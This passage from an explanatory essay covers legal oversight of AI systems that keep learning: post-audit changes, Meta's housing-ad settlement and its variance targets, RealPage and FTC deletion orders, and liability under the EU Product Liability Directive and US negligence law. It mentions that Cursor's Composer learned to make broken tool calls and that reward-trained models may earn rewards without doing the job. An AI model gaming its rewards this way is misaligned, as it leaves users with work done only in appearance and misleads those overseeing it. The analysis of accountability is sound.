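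The accord partly addresses systems that change after an audit. It calls for controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the outside auditor assesses whether those controls work. The audit mainly covers the process, so a favourable finding could be some evidence about later updates. However, Mascellino describes no duty to repeat the audit after an update, and the December deadlines include neither such a duty nor an expiry date for an auditor's findings. A company could apparently meet the published deadlines by hiring an auditor once, then change its model substantially before the auditor reported.

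The quality of the audits could also vary widely. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to examine only a few controls, or could have helped design the controls it examines. The objection is sound, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

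Anthropic has gone further than the published deadlines require. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. A team that stays inside the company could learn, before release, of an important update that an annual visitor might never hear about.

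Embedded auditors may come to see the staff as friends and become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Edwards still expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Rotating auditors regularly would reduce the risk of capture, although each new team would need time to learn how the company's systems had changed.

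## Supervision by courts

The White House accord depends on companies keeping their promises to hire auditors. A court can turn such a promise into an order and punish a company that disobeys, usually with a fine for contempt of court.

Court supervision of a learning system normally starts with a lawsuit over harm the system has allegedly caused. If the company loses, the judge can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. If the two sides settle, they can write the order themselves and ask the judge to adopt it as a judgment. For a system that keeps changing, the order also needs to set a measurable duty, have an independent monitor or reviewer check compliance, require regular reports, and provide a way to return to the judge when the company falls short.

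A supervision order applies for years, so it covers versions of the software that did not exist when the judge signed it. Damages, by contrast, compensate for a past harm, and a company can pay them without changing its software.

### How Meta's system learned who should see housing advertisements

In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements on Facebook and settled the case the same day. The department's *Complaint* (2022) describes how Facebook determined which users saw an advertisement. The advertiser first selected the users who could see it, known as the eligible audience. Each time Facebook had space to fill on a user's screen, it held an automatic auction among the advertisements for which that user was eligible. The winner was the advertisement with the highest score, which combined the advertiser's bid, a measure of quality and a prediction of how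 likely the user was to respond.

The predictions came from machine-learning models that used data on past behaviour, including clicks on housing advertisements. Until 2019, advertisers could exclude users by sex, or by categories closely related to race and religion. People cannot click on advertisements they never receive, so the Justice Department argued that the models would underestimate excluded users' interest. Those users would then continue to see fewer housing advertisements after the exclusions ended. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses this kind of feedback loop.

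An earlier settlement with civil rights groups in 2019 had removed many of the targeting options but had not required Facebook to change how it delivered advertisements. Facebook also agreed to stop using sex, age and some other data in a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. According to the complaint, when testers gave the old tool a list containing only men, 99% of the resulting audience was male. With the new tool, the figure was still above 95%, because other data can reveal a person's sex. Meta denied all liability, and no court ruled on the allegations.

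### What the settlement required

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System to make the people who saw a housing advertisement more similar in sex and estimated ethnicity to those eligible to see it. While an advertisement runs, the system compares the two groups and adjusts the advertisement's chances in later auctions to narrow the gap. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates ethnicity from their surnames and where they live.

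The measure of the gap, called variance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two audiences:

*V* = ½ (|*p*₁ − *e*₁| + |*p*₂ − *e*₂| + …)

Here *p* is a group's expected share of impressions (displays of an advertisement) among the eligible audience, and *e* is its actual share. If men are expected to receive 60% of impressions but receive 68%, women receive 32% instead of the expected 40%. The variance is (8 + 8)/2 = 8 percentage points.

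The judge approved the settlement before the parties had agreed on targets. They met every month while Meta developed the system. If they had failed to agree, the settlement would have lapsed and they would have returned to their earlier legal positions. They agreed in January 2023, and the judge adopted the targets as an order. Each target is the minimum share of advertisements that must stay within a given variance. The table shows the targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions and the results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

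| Measure | Target by April 2023 | Target by August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Ethnicity, variance up to 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Ethnicity, variance up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Four slightly higher targets applied to advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, and Meta met those too.

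These targets suit a learning system because they apply to results. Meta could retrain its models as often as it liked without approval, as long as the advertisements in each four-month period met the targets. But the settlement required Meta to show the Justice Department any new targeting option for housing advertisements 30 days before adding it. If Meta and the Department disagreed about whether the option was allowed, Meta needed the court's approval.

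Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available. This was roughly half a minute of Facebook's 2021 advertising revenue of about $114.9 billion. The continuing duties were much more serious for the company.

### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the independent reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. The reviewer had to be an expert in algorithmic fairness whom neither side had consulted on the case. Meta paid the reviewer's fees. If Meta refused to hand over information, the reviewer could start a dispute process in which the judge was the final step. This gave Guidehouse more power to obtain information than an auditor who relies on the company's goodwill.

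Guidehouse recalculated all eight results for May to August 2024 and got the same figures as Meta. However, it worked from totals that Meta had compiled for each advertisement, because data on individual users were not available. Matching figures show that Meta did the final calculation correctly, but not that the totals were right.

To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse created 10 million artificial users and 10,000 artificial advertisements. It ran them through its own version of the calculation and compared the results with Meta's. The process worked as expected, but the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning a user to an ethnic group. Guidehouse accepted Meta's cut-off of 50% because it was consistent with academic, industry and regulatory practice.

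Guidehouse also found that some of Meta's samples of eligible users were too small and that some impressions were missing from the counts. When it counted every seriously affected advertisement as a failure, the share of advertisements within 10% variance for ethnicity fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. This is good evidence that these two faults did not change the outcome.

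Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that the reviewer verified compliance for the first period. The reviewer also verified compliance for September to December 2023 and January to April 2024.

The judge would not have learned of a failure for a long time. If Meta failed in one period, it only had to explain the cause and describe its remedy. If it failed in two in a row, the parties could begin a formal dispute, and the government had to give Meta at least 60 days to resolve it before going to court. Guidehouse's reports came out about two months after each period ended. If a bad update had taken effect at the start of May, the judge might not have heard about it until the following spring.

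A shorter failure might not have counted. Suppose 94% of advertisements met the 10% limit for sex in each of the first three months and 79% did in the fourth. With equal numbers of advertisements each month, the average would be 90.25%, just above the target.

### How Meta could meet the targets while people lost out

Variance measures how impressions are divided between groups, not how many people see an advertisement. Suppose men and women should each receive half the impressions for a flat, but men receive 600 and women 400, a variance of 10%. Meta could reduce the variance to zero by cutting the men's impressions to 400, which would not help any women. The women's 400 impressions could also come from 400 women seeing the advertisement once or 40 women seeing it ten times.

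The measure can also hide a large loss for a small group. Suppose the expected shares are 55% for white users, 20% for Hispanic users, 15% for African American users and 10% for others. If the African American share drops to 5% and the white share rises to 65%, the variance is 10%. The advertisement would meet the looser limit even though African American users received only a third of their expected impressions.

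From December 2023, the targets also allowed almost 20% of advertisements with at least 300 impressions to exceed 10% variance for ethnicity by any amount. An advertisement with a million impressions counted the same as one with 1,001, so Meta could have met the targets while its largest housing campaigns stayed badly skewed.

Some evidence suggests that the system had a drawback the targets did not measure. In experiments with real advertisements, it reduced variance but raised the price of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people. The targets still required Meta to narrow a gap it might otherwise have left alone, but a better order would also have tracked the number of different people reached in each group.

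### When the oversight was due to end

The settlement ran until 27 June 2026 and did not renew automatically. Meta's duty to run the system and report on it ended that day unless the parties agreed to an extension, and none is publicly known. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but the government would have to sue again to get new targets if the skew returned.

The reviewer reports listed on the Justice Department's page for the case stop well before that date. There are five, and the last covers the period to August 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025. Reports were due every four months for the rest of the term, but the settlement did not require anyone to publish them. Meta had to keep the information it gave the reviewer only until the settlement ended, which could make it hard to compare a future version of the system with the ones that met the targets.

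The judge did little visible work. The court's docket, as reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, had no new entry between January 2023 and November 2025. The gap may mean the arrangement worked without disputes, but it also means that day-to-day supervision depended on the reviewer and the Justice Department.

### A newer settlement with a more flexible auditor

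In August 2026, Meta settled with a group of states over teenagers' use of its platforms. The settlement lets an independent auditor examine Meta's data, systems and records and speak to its staff, except where legal privilege applies, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general, and the courts can enforce or modify the judgments.

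The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, notes that the auditor will also set or approve the methods and measures of compliance. A poor measure should therefore be easier to correct than under the housing settlement, which provided for amendments only when both sides agreed. The institute still doubts whether the auditor will have enough access and independence, and the public will see only non-confidential summaries of the auditor's work.

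Most of Meta's duties last ten years, but EPIC, a privacy group, reports that the independent auditing lasts only five. After that, the states may have to detect violations without an auditor, in products that have probably changed a great deal.

### RealPage and limits on what a system may learn from

In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department had alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that the software used it to align their prices.

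The proposed judgment sets different rules for the data used to run the software and the data used to train it. When the software recommends a rent, it may not use private information from the landlord's competitors. RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its models may not estimate location effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor to check its compliance. The settlement will become a binding judgment only if a judge approves it.

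In Gillis and colleagues' terms, these are mainly rules about inputs, whereas Meta's targets were rules about outcomes. An input rule can restrict learning directly. If RealPage retrained a model every night on current leases, it would break the rule even if nobody could show that rents had risen as a result. The monitor could not detect this from the recommended rents alone, so the version records would have to show which data went into each version and how old the data were.

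A system can follow an input rule and still cause the harm. Landlords' prices might keep moving together because the software learned similar strategies from public listings and older data. A monitor who checked only the data would report full compliance. Meta's tool for finding similar users showed how much a model can infer after its maker removes sensitive data. For a pricing system, a sensible court order would combine limits on data with a measure of whether competitors' prices are still moving together.

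### Orders to delete what a system has learned

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has used a more drastic remedy. In December 2023, it announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers, especially women and people of colour, and that Rite Aid failed to test the system's accuracy before using it or track false matches afterwards.

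The order banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The FTC had earlier ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models trained on its users' photos, and a 2022 settlement required the company formerly known as Weight Watchers to delete algorithms built with children's data.

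Deleting only the data would let a company keep much of the benefit of collecting it, because a trained model works without the original images. Nobody can reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights either, so deleting the whole model is often the only way to be sure the pattern is gone.

The remedy is hard to apply to a system with many versions. Suppose a company trains version 1 partly on photos it should not have collected, then develops versions 2 to 10 by further training on lawful data. All ten derive from the photos. Without a record of which version came from which, neither the company nor the FTC could say with confidence which models to delete. Customers may also have tuned their own copies.

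Deleting a model also does not prevent a new one from learning the same bad behaviour from lawful data. An order to delete the version of Cursor's Composer that made broken tool calls would have removed that behaviour, but a new model trained in the same way could have learned it again. In such a case, the order would need to require changes to the training process.

### Courts compared with agencies

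*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) compares courts with regulatory agencies. Courts are good at examining a concrete harm and deciding who should answer for it. But they usually act only after someone has been hurt, they deal with one dispute at a time, and judges rarely have technical staff. Agencies can hire experts and set rules in advance for a whole industry.

The housing case supports the complaint about delay. The government filed its first administrative complaint in August 2018, and Meta's first numerical targets fell due in April 2023, more than four and a half years later. Meta's models could have gone through many versions in that time. The case also shows how narrow a court order can be. The settlement imposed no duties on other advertising companies and covered only housing advertisements, although Meta voluntarily extended the system to jobs and credit.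 In 2025 a civil rights group alleged in a separate suit that Meta steered for-profit colleges' advertisements towards Black users (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*).

Scherer's point about expertise needs qualifying, because the court had help from an outside reviewer, and government lawyers negotiated the measure with Meta over several months. The resulting order was more precise than the monitoring duty in Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which has no numerical limit. The court also kept its authority over the case, so it could respond to failures after the settlement as well as to the original harm.

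Relying on outside experts has limits, though. Guidehouse was responsible for verifying the agreed targets, but not for assessing whether they were the right ones. The judge approved the settlement within a week of receiving it. In the case about teenagers, the judge signed the judgment on the day the parties asked for it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Judges are entitled to rely on a negotiated agreement, but approving one this quickly leaves little time to look for ways a company could meet a measure without helping anyone.

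The contrast between courts and agencies is also less clear in practice. The US housing department investigated Meta, the Justice Department negotiated the order, and the court made it binding. This arrangement can work well, but disputes may later arise over who is in charge. For example, a lawyer for Meta has argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. A company that updates its software weekly could make many changes during such a dispute.

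Enforcement also depends on who has the right to take the company back to court. The federal government held that right in the housing case, and the participating governments hold it in the case about teenagers. JURIST reports that the newer settlement does not let private parties sue over violations of its terms, although it leaves their independent claims intact. Someone harmed by a learned change would therefore have to bring a separate case and establish who was legally responsible for that change.

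## Who is liable when a learned change causes harm

Wilf-Townsend describes an imaginary case in which three parties contribute to one harmful change. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it as a specialised tool. An insurance agent then uses the tool, which keeps learning from that use and eventually begins to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent did not intend this and may not have noticed.

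### What each party could have done

Wilf-Townsend leaves open which of the three should pay. A fair answer depends on what each party controlled, could have foreseen and could have checked.

| Party | Controlled | Could foresee | Could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original training and safeguards, and the terms on which others may retrain the model | That further training can weaken safeguards | Whether the safeguards survive typical retraining |
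| Software company | The retraining, and how far the tool may change in use | That insurance data can reveal a client's race indirectly | Each agent's copy, using pairs of test applications that differ only in signs of race |
| Insurance agent | Daily use of the tool | Very little without technical training | Individual decisions that look odd |

The agent's use caused the change, but the agent was the least able to detect it. Suppose the agent handles 200 applications a year from each of two ethnic groups, and the tool rejects 10% of one group and 15% of the other. That is 20 rejections against 30, and a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The software company could run thousands of test applications through the same copy and find the difference quickly.

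The software company therefore seems to deserve the largest share of the liability, because it knew the insurance business and chose to sell a tool that could change in use. The developer's share would grow if it had supplied the learning feature or knew that retraining removed its safeguards. But if an agent trained the tool to discriminate on purpose, Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding such a user liable for the result.

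AI labs are the obvious parties to regulate because they currently have most of the expertise and control. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning in use would give users control over a model's behaviour without the knowledge to manage it.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing liability according to what led to the harm. If the outside world changed, the developer would be liable. For example, the developer of a system that reads car number plates should update it when a country redesigns its plates. If someone tricked a system that rarely changes, for example by entering a car park with a fake plate, the car park's operator would bear the loss. But if a continuously updated system picked up something harmful from the people who use it, the developer and the deployer would be jointly liable. In the insurance case, this would make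 the developer and the software company liable. The paper also proposes requiring them to correct unlawful results quickly and barring them from passing this duty on to users by contract.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person knew enough about the machine and had enough control over it. A learning machine changes its behaviour after release, in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict. Matthias concluded that in some cases it would be unfair to blame anyone.

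One reply is that the maker chose to release a system that can learn. Cursor could not have predicted that Composer would learn to make broken tool calls, but any company that trains a model on rewards can foresee that the model may find a way to earn them without doing the job. The maker also decides how far the system may change and how often someone checks it, so it partly causes the unpredictability. This reply is convincing when the company was careless, but weaker when it took every reasonable precaution and still released a version that hurt someone.

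When a learned change causes harm, it is better to treat compensation separately from blame. The law often makes a business pay for harm that was not its fault, because the business profits from the activity and can insure against the risk. The victim could therefore be compensated even if no one is at fault.

Another reply is that responsibility in these cases is shared rather than missing. The law professor Sundholm argues in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech* that clinicians, hospitals and developers each bear some responsibility when an adaptive medical tool injures a patient, because the tool depends on all of them. The practical difficulty is then working out each party's share, which is easier with good version records.

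### What the new EU directive covers

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes strict liability, which means that an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product.

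The directive would not help the insurance clients. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. According to the recitals in the text published by the Council of the European Union, discrimination or purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself. The clients would have to rely on other laws, such as national rules against discrimination.

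A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped them. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims that included harm to fundamental rights, according to *On the Legal Aspects of Responsible AI* (Onitiu, Yazdanpanah and colleagues). The EU has since dropped the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers disagree about reviving it.

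A hypothetical case of physical injury better shows how the new directive works. An app recommends insulin doses and learns from each patient's blood sugar readings. Eight months after a patient installs it, the app recommends far too high a dose, and the patient ends up in hospital.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The app's maker could not avoid liability by warning patients that doses might change as the app learned, because the recitals state that a warning does not make a defective product safe.

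Onitiu and colleagues, who wrote about an earlier draft, object that the idea of a defect depends on a clear standard of performance. They argue that such standards for adaptive medical AI, if they exist at all, come mostly from academic research or from the makers. An approved change plan could supply part of the standard. If the plan required the app's doses to stay within 10% of a specialist's and the app recommended twice the specialist's dose, the patient would have strong evidence of a defect.

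The recitals also let a court find a product defective because another from the same production series has already proved defective. This would help patients who all received the same faulty update, but much less if each copy of the app had learned separately, because a fault in one copy might not exist in another.

### Defects that arise after the sale

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Without an exception, this defence would cover most learned changes, so the directive removes it for defects in software that is still within the manufacturer's control. The recitals specifically mention machine-learning algorithms.

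The definition of control is broad. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else, as it can for almost any app connected to the internet. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, though not if the owner failed to install one that was available.

A maker might try to end its control by selling a device that learns offline and cannot receive updates. This would be bad for patients, because nobody could repair the device remotely. It also might not protect the maker, because a patient could argue that the defect was the learning method's lack of safe limits, which was already present on the day of the sale.

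### When someone else changes the product

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Article 25 of the AI Act transfers regulatory duties in a similar way. If a chain of clinics retrained the insulin app without permission and gave it to patients, the chain would be liable for defects in the new version.

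The chain has a defence if it can prove that the defect lay in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This is easy to prove for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but much harder for a neural network, because retraining can change all the weights at once. If the chain had added a thin layer of new weights to a frozen model, it could remove the layer and run the patient's case again. If the original model produced the same overdose, that would be good evidence that the fault was there before the modification.

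If the app's maker authorised the retraining, however, the modification is within the maker's control, so the maker stays liable and the clinics do not become the manufacturer under this rule. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to an outside component merely by making the connection technically possible. But a maker that sold retraining as a feature would find it much harder to deny consent.

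The developer of the language model inside a product can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the product defective. The patient can then claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies can divide the cost between themselves. No contract can limit what they owe the patient. Free, open-source models developed outside any commercial activity are exempt, so a company that builds a product on one may have to pay all the compensation itself.

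### Evidence and presumptions

The patient with the insulin app has no access to its version records, which would often defeat a claim. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The court can require the company to present it in an understandable form, and may protect trade secrets. Under the recitals, disclosure also covers new documents the company must compile from its existing data, such as a list of every change to the app before the overdose.

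The court presumes the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court also presumes a defect if the product lacks the logging equipment required by law. Once the patient establishes a defect, the court presumes it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.

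Another presumption, the one that matters most for AI, applies when a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and under them the claimant is not expected to explain how the system works internally.

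The company can rebut all these presumptions, so good records protect a careful company as well as its customers. For instance, the app's log might show that the patient took a different dose from the one the app recommended.

The duty to disclose may not help a patient if the records no longer exist. It covers evidence at the company's disposal, and the AI Act lets companies delete some logs after six months. A company that had lawfully deleted its logs could argue that it had nothing to disclose. The patient would then need the presumption for complex cases, which still requires evidence that a defect was likely.

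### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Under the directive, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. The relevant time can include the whole period in which the manufacturer kept control of the product.

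The defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, so it isn't enough that nobody can predict exactly what a model will learn. If the app's maker released a new version every month and an ordinary test would have revealed the high doses, the defence should fail. It is stronger if the app changed its behaviour minutes before the overdose. Even then, the patient could argue that the defect was the lack of a maximum dose, which any engineer could have discovered before release.

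Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence and add exclusions for particular types of product. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products, and Hungary limits it for medicines. A patient in Finland could therefore win a case that a patient with the same claim would lose in Germany.

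### How learning affects the time limits

An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue also ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this longer limit, because the law treats the modified product as new. Recital 40 applies this rule to modifications "due to the continuous learning of an AI system", and the limit restarts when the modification is actually made.

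Suppose the insulin app went on sale in January 2027. Claims would normally expire in January 2037. If the app changed substantially through learning in June 2033, claims over the modified app would expire in June 2043. Without saved versions, it would be hard to establish when the change happened.

Updates that are not substantial modifications leave the original ten-year limit in place. The directive takes its definition of a substantial modification from product safety law where one exists, and otherwise uses a test that excludes changes foreseen in the first risk assessment. A company that describes its future changes broadly can therefore avoid a new conformity assessment and keep the earlier expiry date. It is still liable during those ten years for defects that arise under its control.

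The same rule could bring older products under the new directive. An app sold in 2025 falls under the 1985 directive. But if learning substantially changes the app in 2028, a court would probably treat it as a new product and apply the new directive.

All of this depends on national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for the presumption in complex cases, which could make claims easier to win there.

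### Negligence and product claims in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so an injured person usually sues under state law. Sundholm examines how such claims would work for DLeye, an imaginary adaptive tool that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. In the example, a clinic takes the photograph, and a doctor sees the patient only if DLeye finds disease. DLeye misses a case, and the patient is harmed.

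In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. The clinic's staff followed the accepted practice of relying on DLeye when it found nothing, so a claim against them fails, and so does a claim that the hospital must answer for their negligence. The patient could accuse the hospital itself of poor training or supervision, but it may have met every relevant standard.

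A patient who brings a product claim faces different obstacles. To prove a design defect, the patient generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, though some courts ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect. A claim for failure to warn also requires a foreseeable risk. Sundholm doubts that patients can meet these tests, because an adaptive, opaque system produces results that nobody expected.

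This seems too pessimistic where a system has learned from its users, because the risk that an update will make the system worse is well known, even if the exact error could not be foreseen. A patient could propose a release test, a limit on learning or an automatic rollback as the alternative design. It would be harder to prove that the alternative would have prevented this particular error, and that may be impossible without saved versions of the system. A European court could ease this burden with a presumption, but an American patient would usually have to meet it in full.

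Sundholm explains that federal premarket approval largely protects medical devices from state requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court extended this protection to ordinary injury claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused protection to a device cleared through the less demanding 510(k) route.

Most AI devices use the 510(k) route, and Fibresolve used the De Novo route. Sundholm treats both as open to state claims. An authorised change plan does not give such a device immunity. The maker of a device with premarket approval could reasonably argue that its protection from such claims extends to changes made under its plan, since the FDA reviewed the plan too. That argument would fail if the maker had departed from the plan, because patients may still sue over violations of FDA requirements.

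### Sundholm's shared liability

Sundholm proposes combining more flexible approval with continuing liability. The FDA would approve an adaptive tool based on a plan describing its users, the processes they will follow and the technology itself. Courts would probably not treat this approval as the detailed review needed to block state-law claims, so patients could still sue.

All the parties that worked together to develop and use the tool would then be jointly liable, under a doctrine called common enterprise liability. The patient would not have to identify which of them was at fault. The law professor David Vladeck had suggested the same doctrine for self-driving cars, to cover any injury where nobody could establish fault. Sundholm would limit it to cases in which the tool performs below its own usual standard.

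In Sundholm's example, DLeye finds 90% of disease and competent doctors find 70%. After its fifth update, it misses a case that all the previous versions would have caught but a competent doctor would have missed. The developer, the hospital and the clinicians would share liability, even though the new version is still better than a doctor. Comparing each version with earlier ones suits an adaptive system because the standard rises as the system improves. It also gives companies a reason to keep old versions, which they would need to defend themselves.

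Whether patients harmed by an update are compensated depends largely on whether "usual standard" refers to average performance or to the individual patient. Suppose that among 1,000 people with the disease, version 4 finds 900. Version 5 finds 920 but misses 30 whom version 4 would have found. If the standard is average performance, those 30 people would get nothing, because the tool has improved overall. Sundholm leans towards compensating them but does not develop the argument. Compensation would be fairer to the 30, but it would give the developer an incentive to avoid their claims by keeping version 4, which finds 20 fewer people in total. If courts do compensate them, a fund that spread the cost across everyone who benefited from the update would weaken this incentive.

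A standard based on recent averages would also permit bio-creep, unless courts compared the tool with its best approved version.

Dividing the cost is difficult too. Sundholm worries that a powerful hospital system could push most of it onto developers and clinicians, so he wants courts to require proportional shares. A panel of experts could set the shares, but Sundholm concedes that the panel would struggle for the same reasons that fault is hard to establish.

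### How oversight changes the result

Records can decide a case, because replaying the incident on saved versions of the system may tie the harm to an update. If every version would have made the same mistake, the update did not cause the harm, but the manufacturer may still be liable because the product may have been defective from the start.

An ignored alarm is especially damaging in a negligence case because it shows that the company knew of the danger. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the Learned Hand formula, which some American courts use to judge care. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

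*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose having nurses check the insulin app's doses for a month would cost $50,000, and a serious overdose would cause a $1 million loss. If the chance of an overdose that month is 1%, the expected loss is $10,000 and the company may reasonably do without the nurses. If an alarm raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss is $200,000 and the company has to act. Rollback may cost even less than the nurses, which makes inaction even harder to defend. Htin argues similarly that developers should be legally expected to fix known faults quickly, because software updates cost much less than physical recalls.

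Monitoring can produce evidence against a company, which gives it a reason not to look for problems. Courts can reduce this temptation by treating a failure to monitor as negligence in itself. The European rules also help, because liability for a defect does not depend on what the company knew. Under those rules, a recall or an improved version does not automatically prove that the earlier product was defective, so a company can repair a fault without conceding the case.

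Complying with an approved plan gives a company only limited protection from liability. In Europe, compliance can help to show that a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, but under the directive it is a complete defence only if obeying the law caused the defect. Although breaking a safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect, following every rule does not create a presumption that the product was free of defects.

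Under Htin's proposal, if an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer proved it had followed a recognised standard for managing risks. Texas already gives developers some protection from liability if they comply with such a standard. Htin's proposal would make the law more predictable, but a company can follow a sound process and still release a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Any such protection should therefore also depend on test results for the version that caused the harm.

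### Users who cannot meet a duty to monitor

Monitoring duties could shift liability to the wrong people. A hospital might tell its doctors to check every output of an adaptive tool, then blame a doctor who misses one error. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge" and gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been watching a television show, with negligent homicide.

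People are poor at monitoring a machine that is usually right. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot guide during a simulated fire, even though it had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked. Monitoring may also be impossible. If a tool finds tumours from patterns that no human can see, a doctor cannot confirm its results by looking at the scan again. Learning adds another risk. Onitiu and colleagues point out that a trained doctor might use a tool in a way that teaches it from wrong or incomplete data.

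One answer is to give each party the duties it can carry out. Htin would require developers to build systems that people can oversee, and deployers to design the work around human limits and train staff to handle failures. If a hospital gave a doctor ten seconds to check each scan, the hospital would then be negligent, not the doctor. Kretschmer and colleagues' proposed ban on passing the duty of correction down the chain would stop a vendor from using its contract to undo this arrangement.

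Htin prefers negligence to strict liability partly because a duty of care can continue as a system changes, whereas a defect test assesses a product once. The new European directive weakens that argument, since it keeps manufacturers strictly liable for defects that arise while they control the product. It also protects users better when a defective app and a doctor's mistake both contribute to an injury, because the manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount, although national law may allow the manufacturer to recover some of that from the doctor.

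Under the directive, a court may reduce the compensation of a patient who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm. A reduction is reasonable if the app displayed a clear safety warning for weeks, but much less so if the update was one of dozens with the same vague description. A maker can largely avoid the problem by installing urgent safety updates automatically.

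Users should keep some duties, because they often see problems first. The insurance agent could not have tested the tool for racial bias, but could have reported a strange rejection or a client's complaint. A duty to report such things would demand little of the agent and would give the software company a reason to test that agent's copy of the tool.

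## Whether oversight should be required, and in what form

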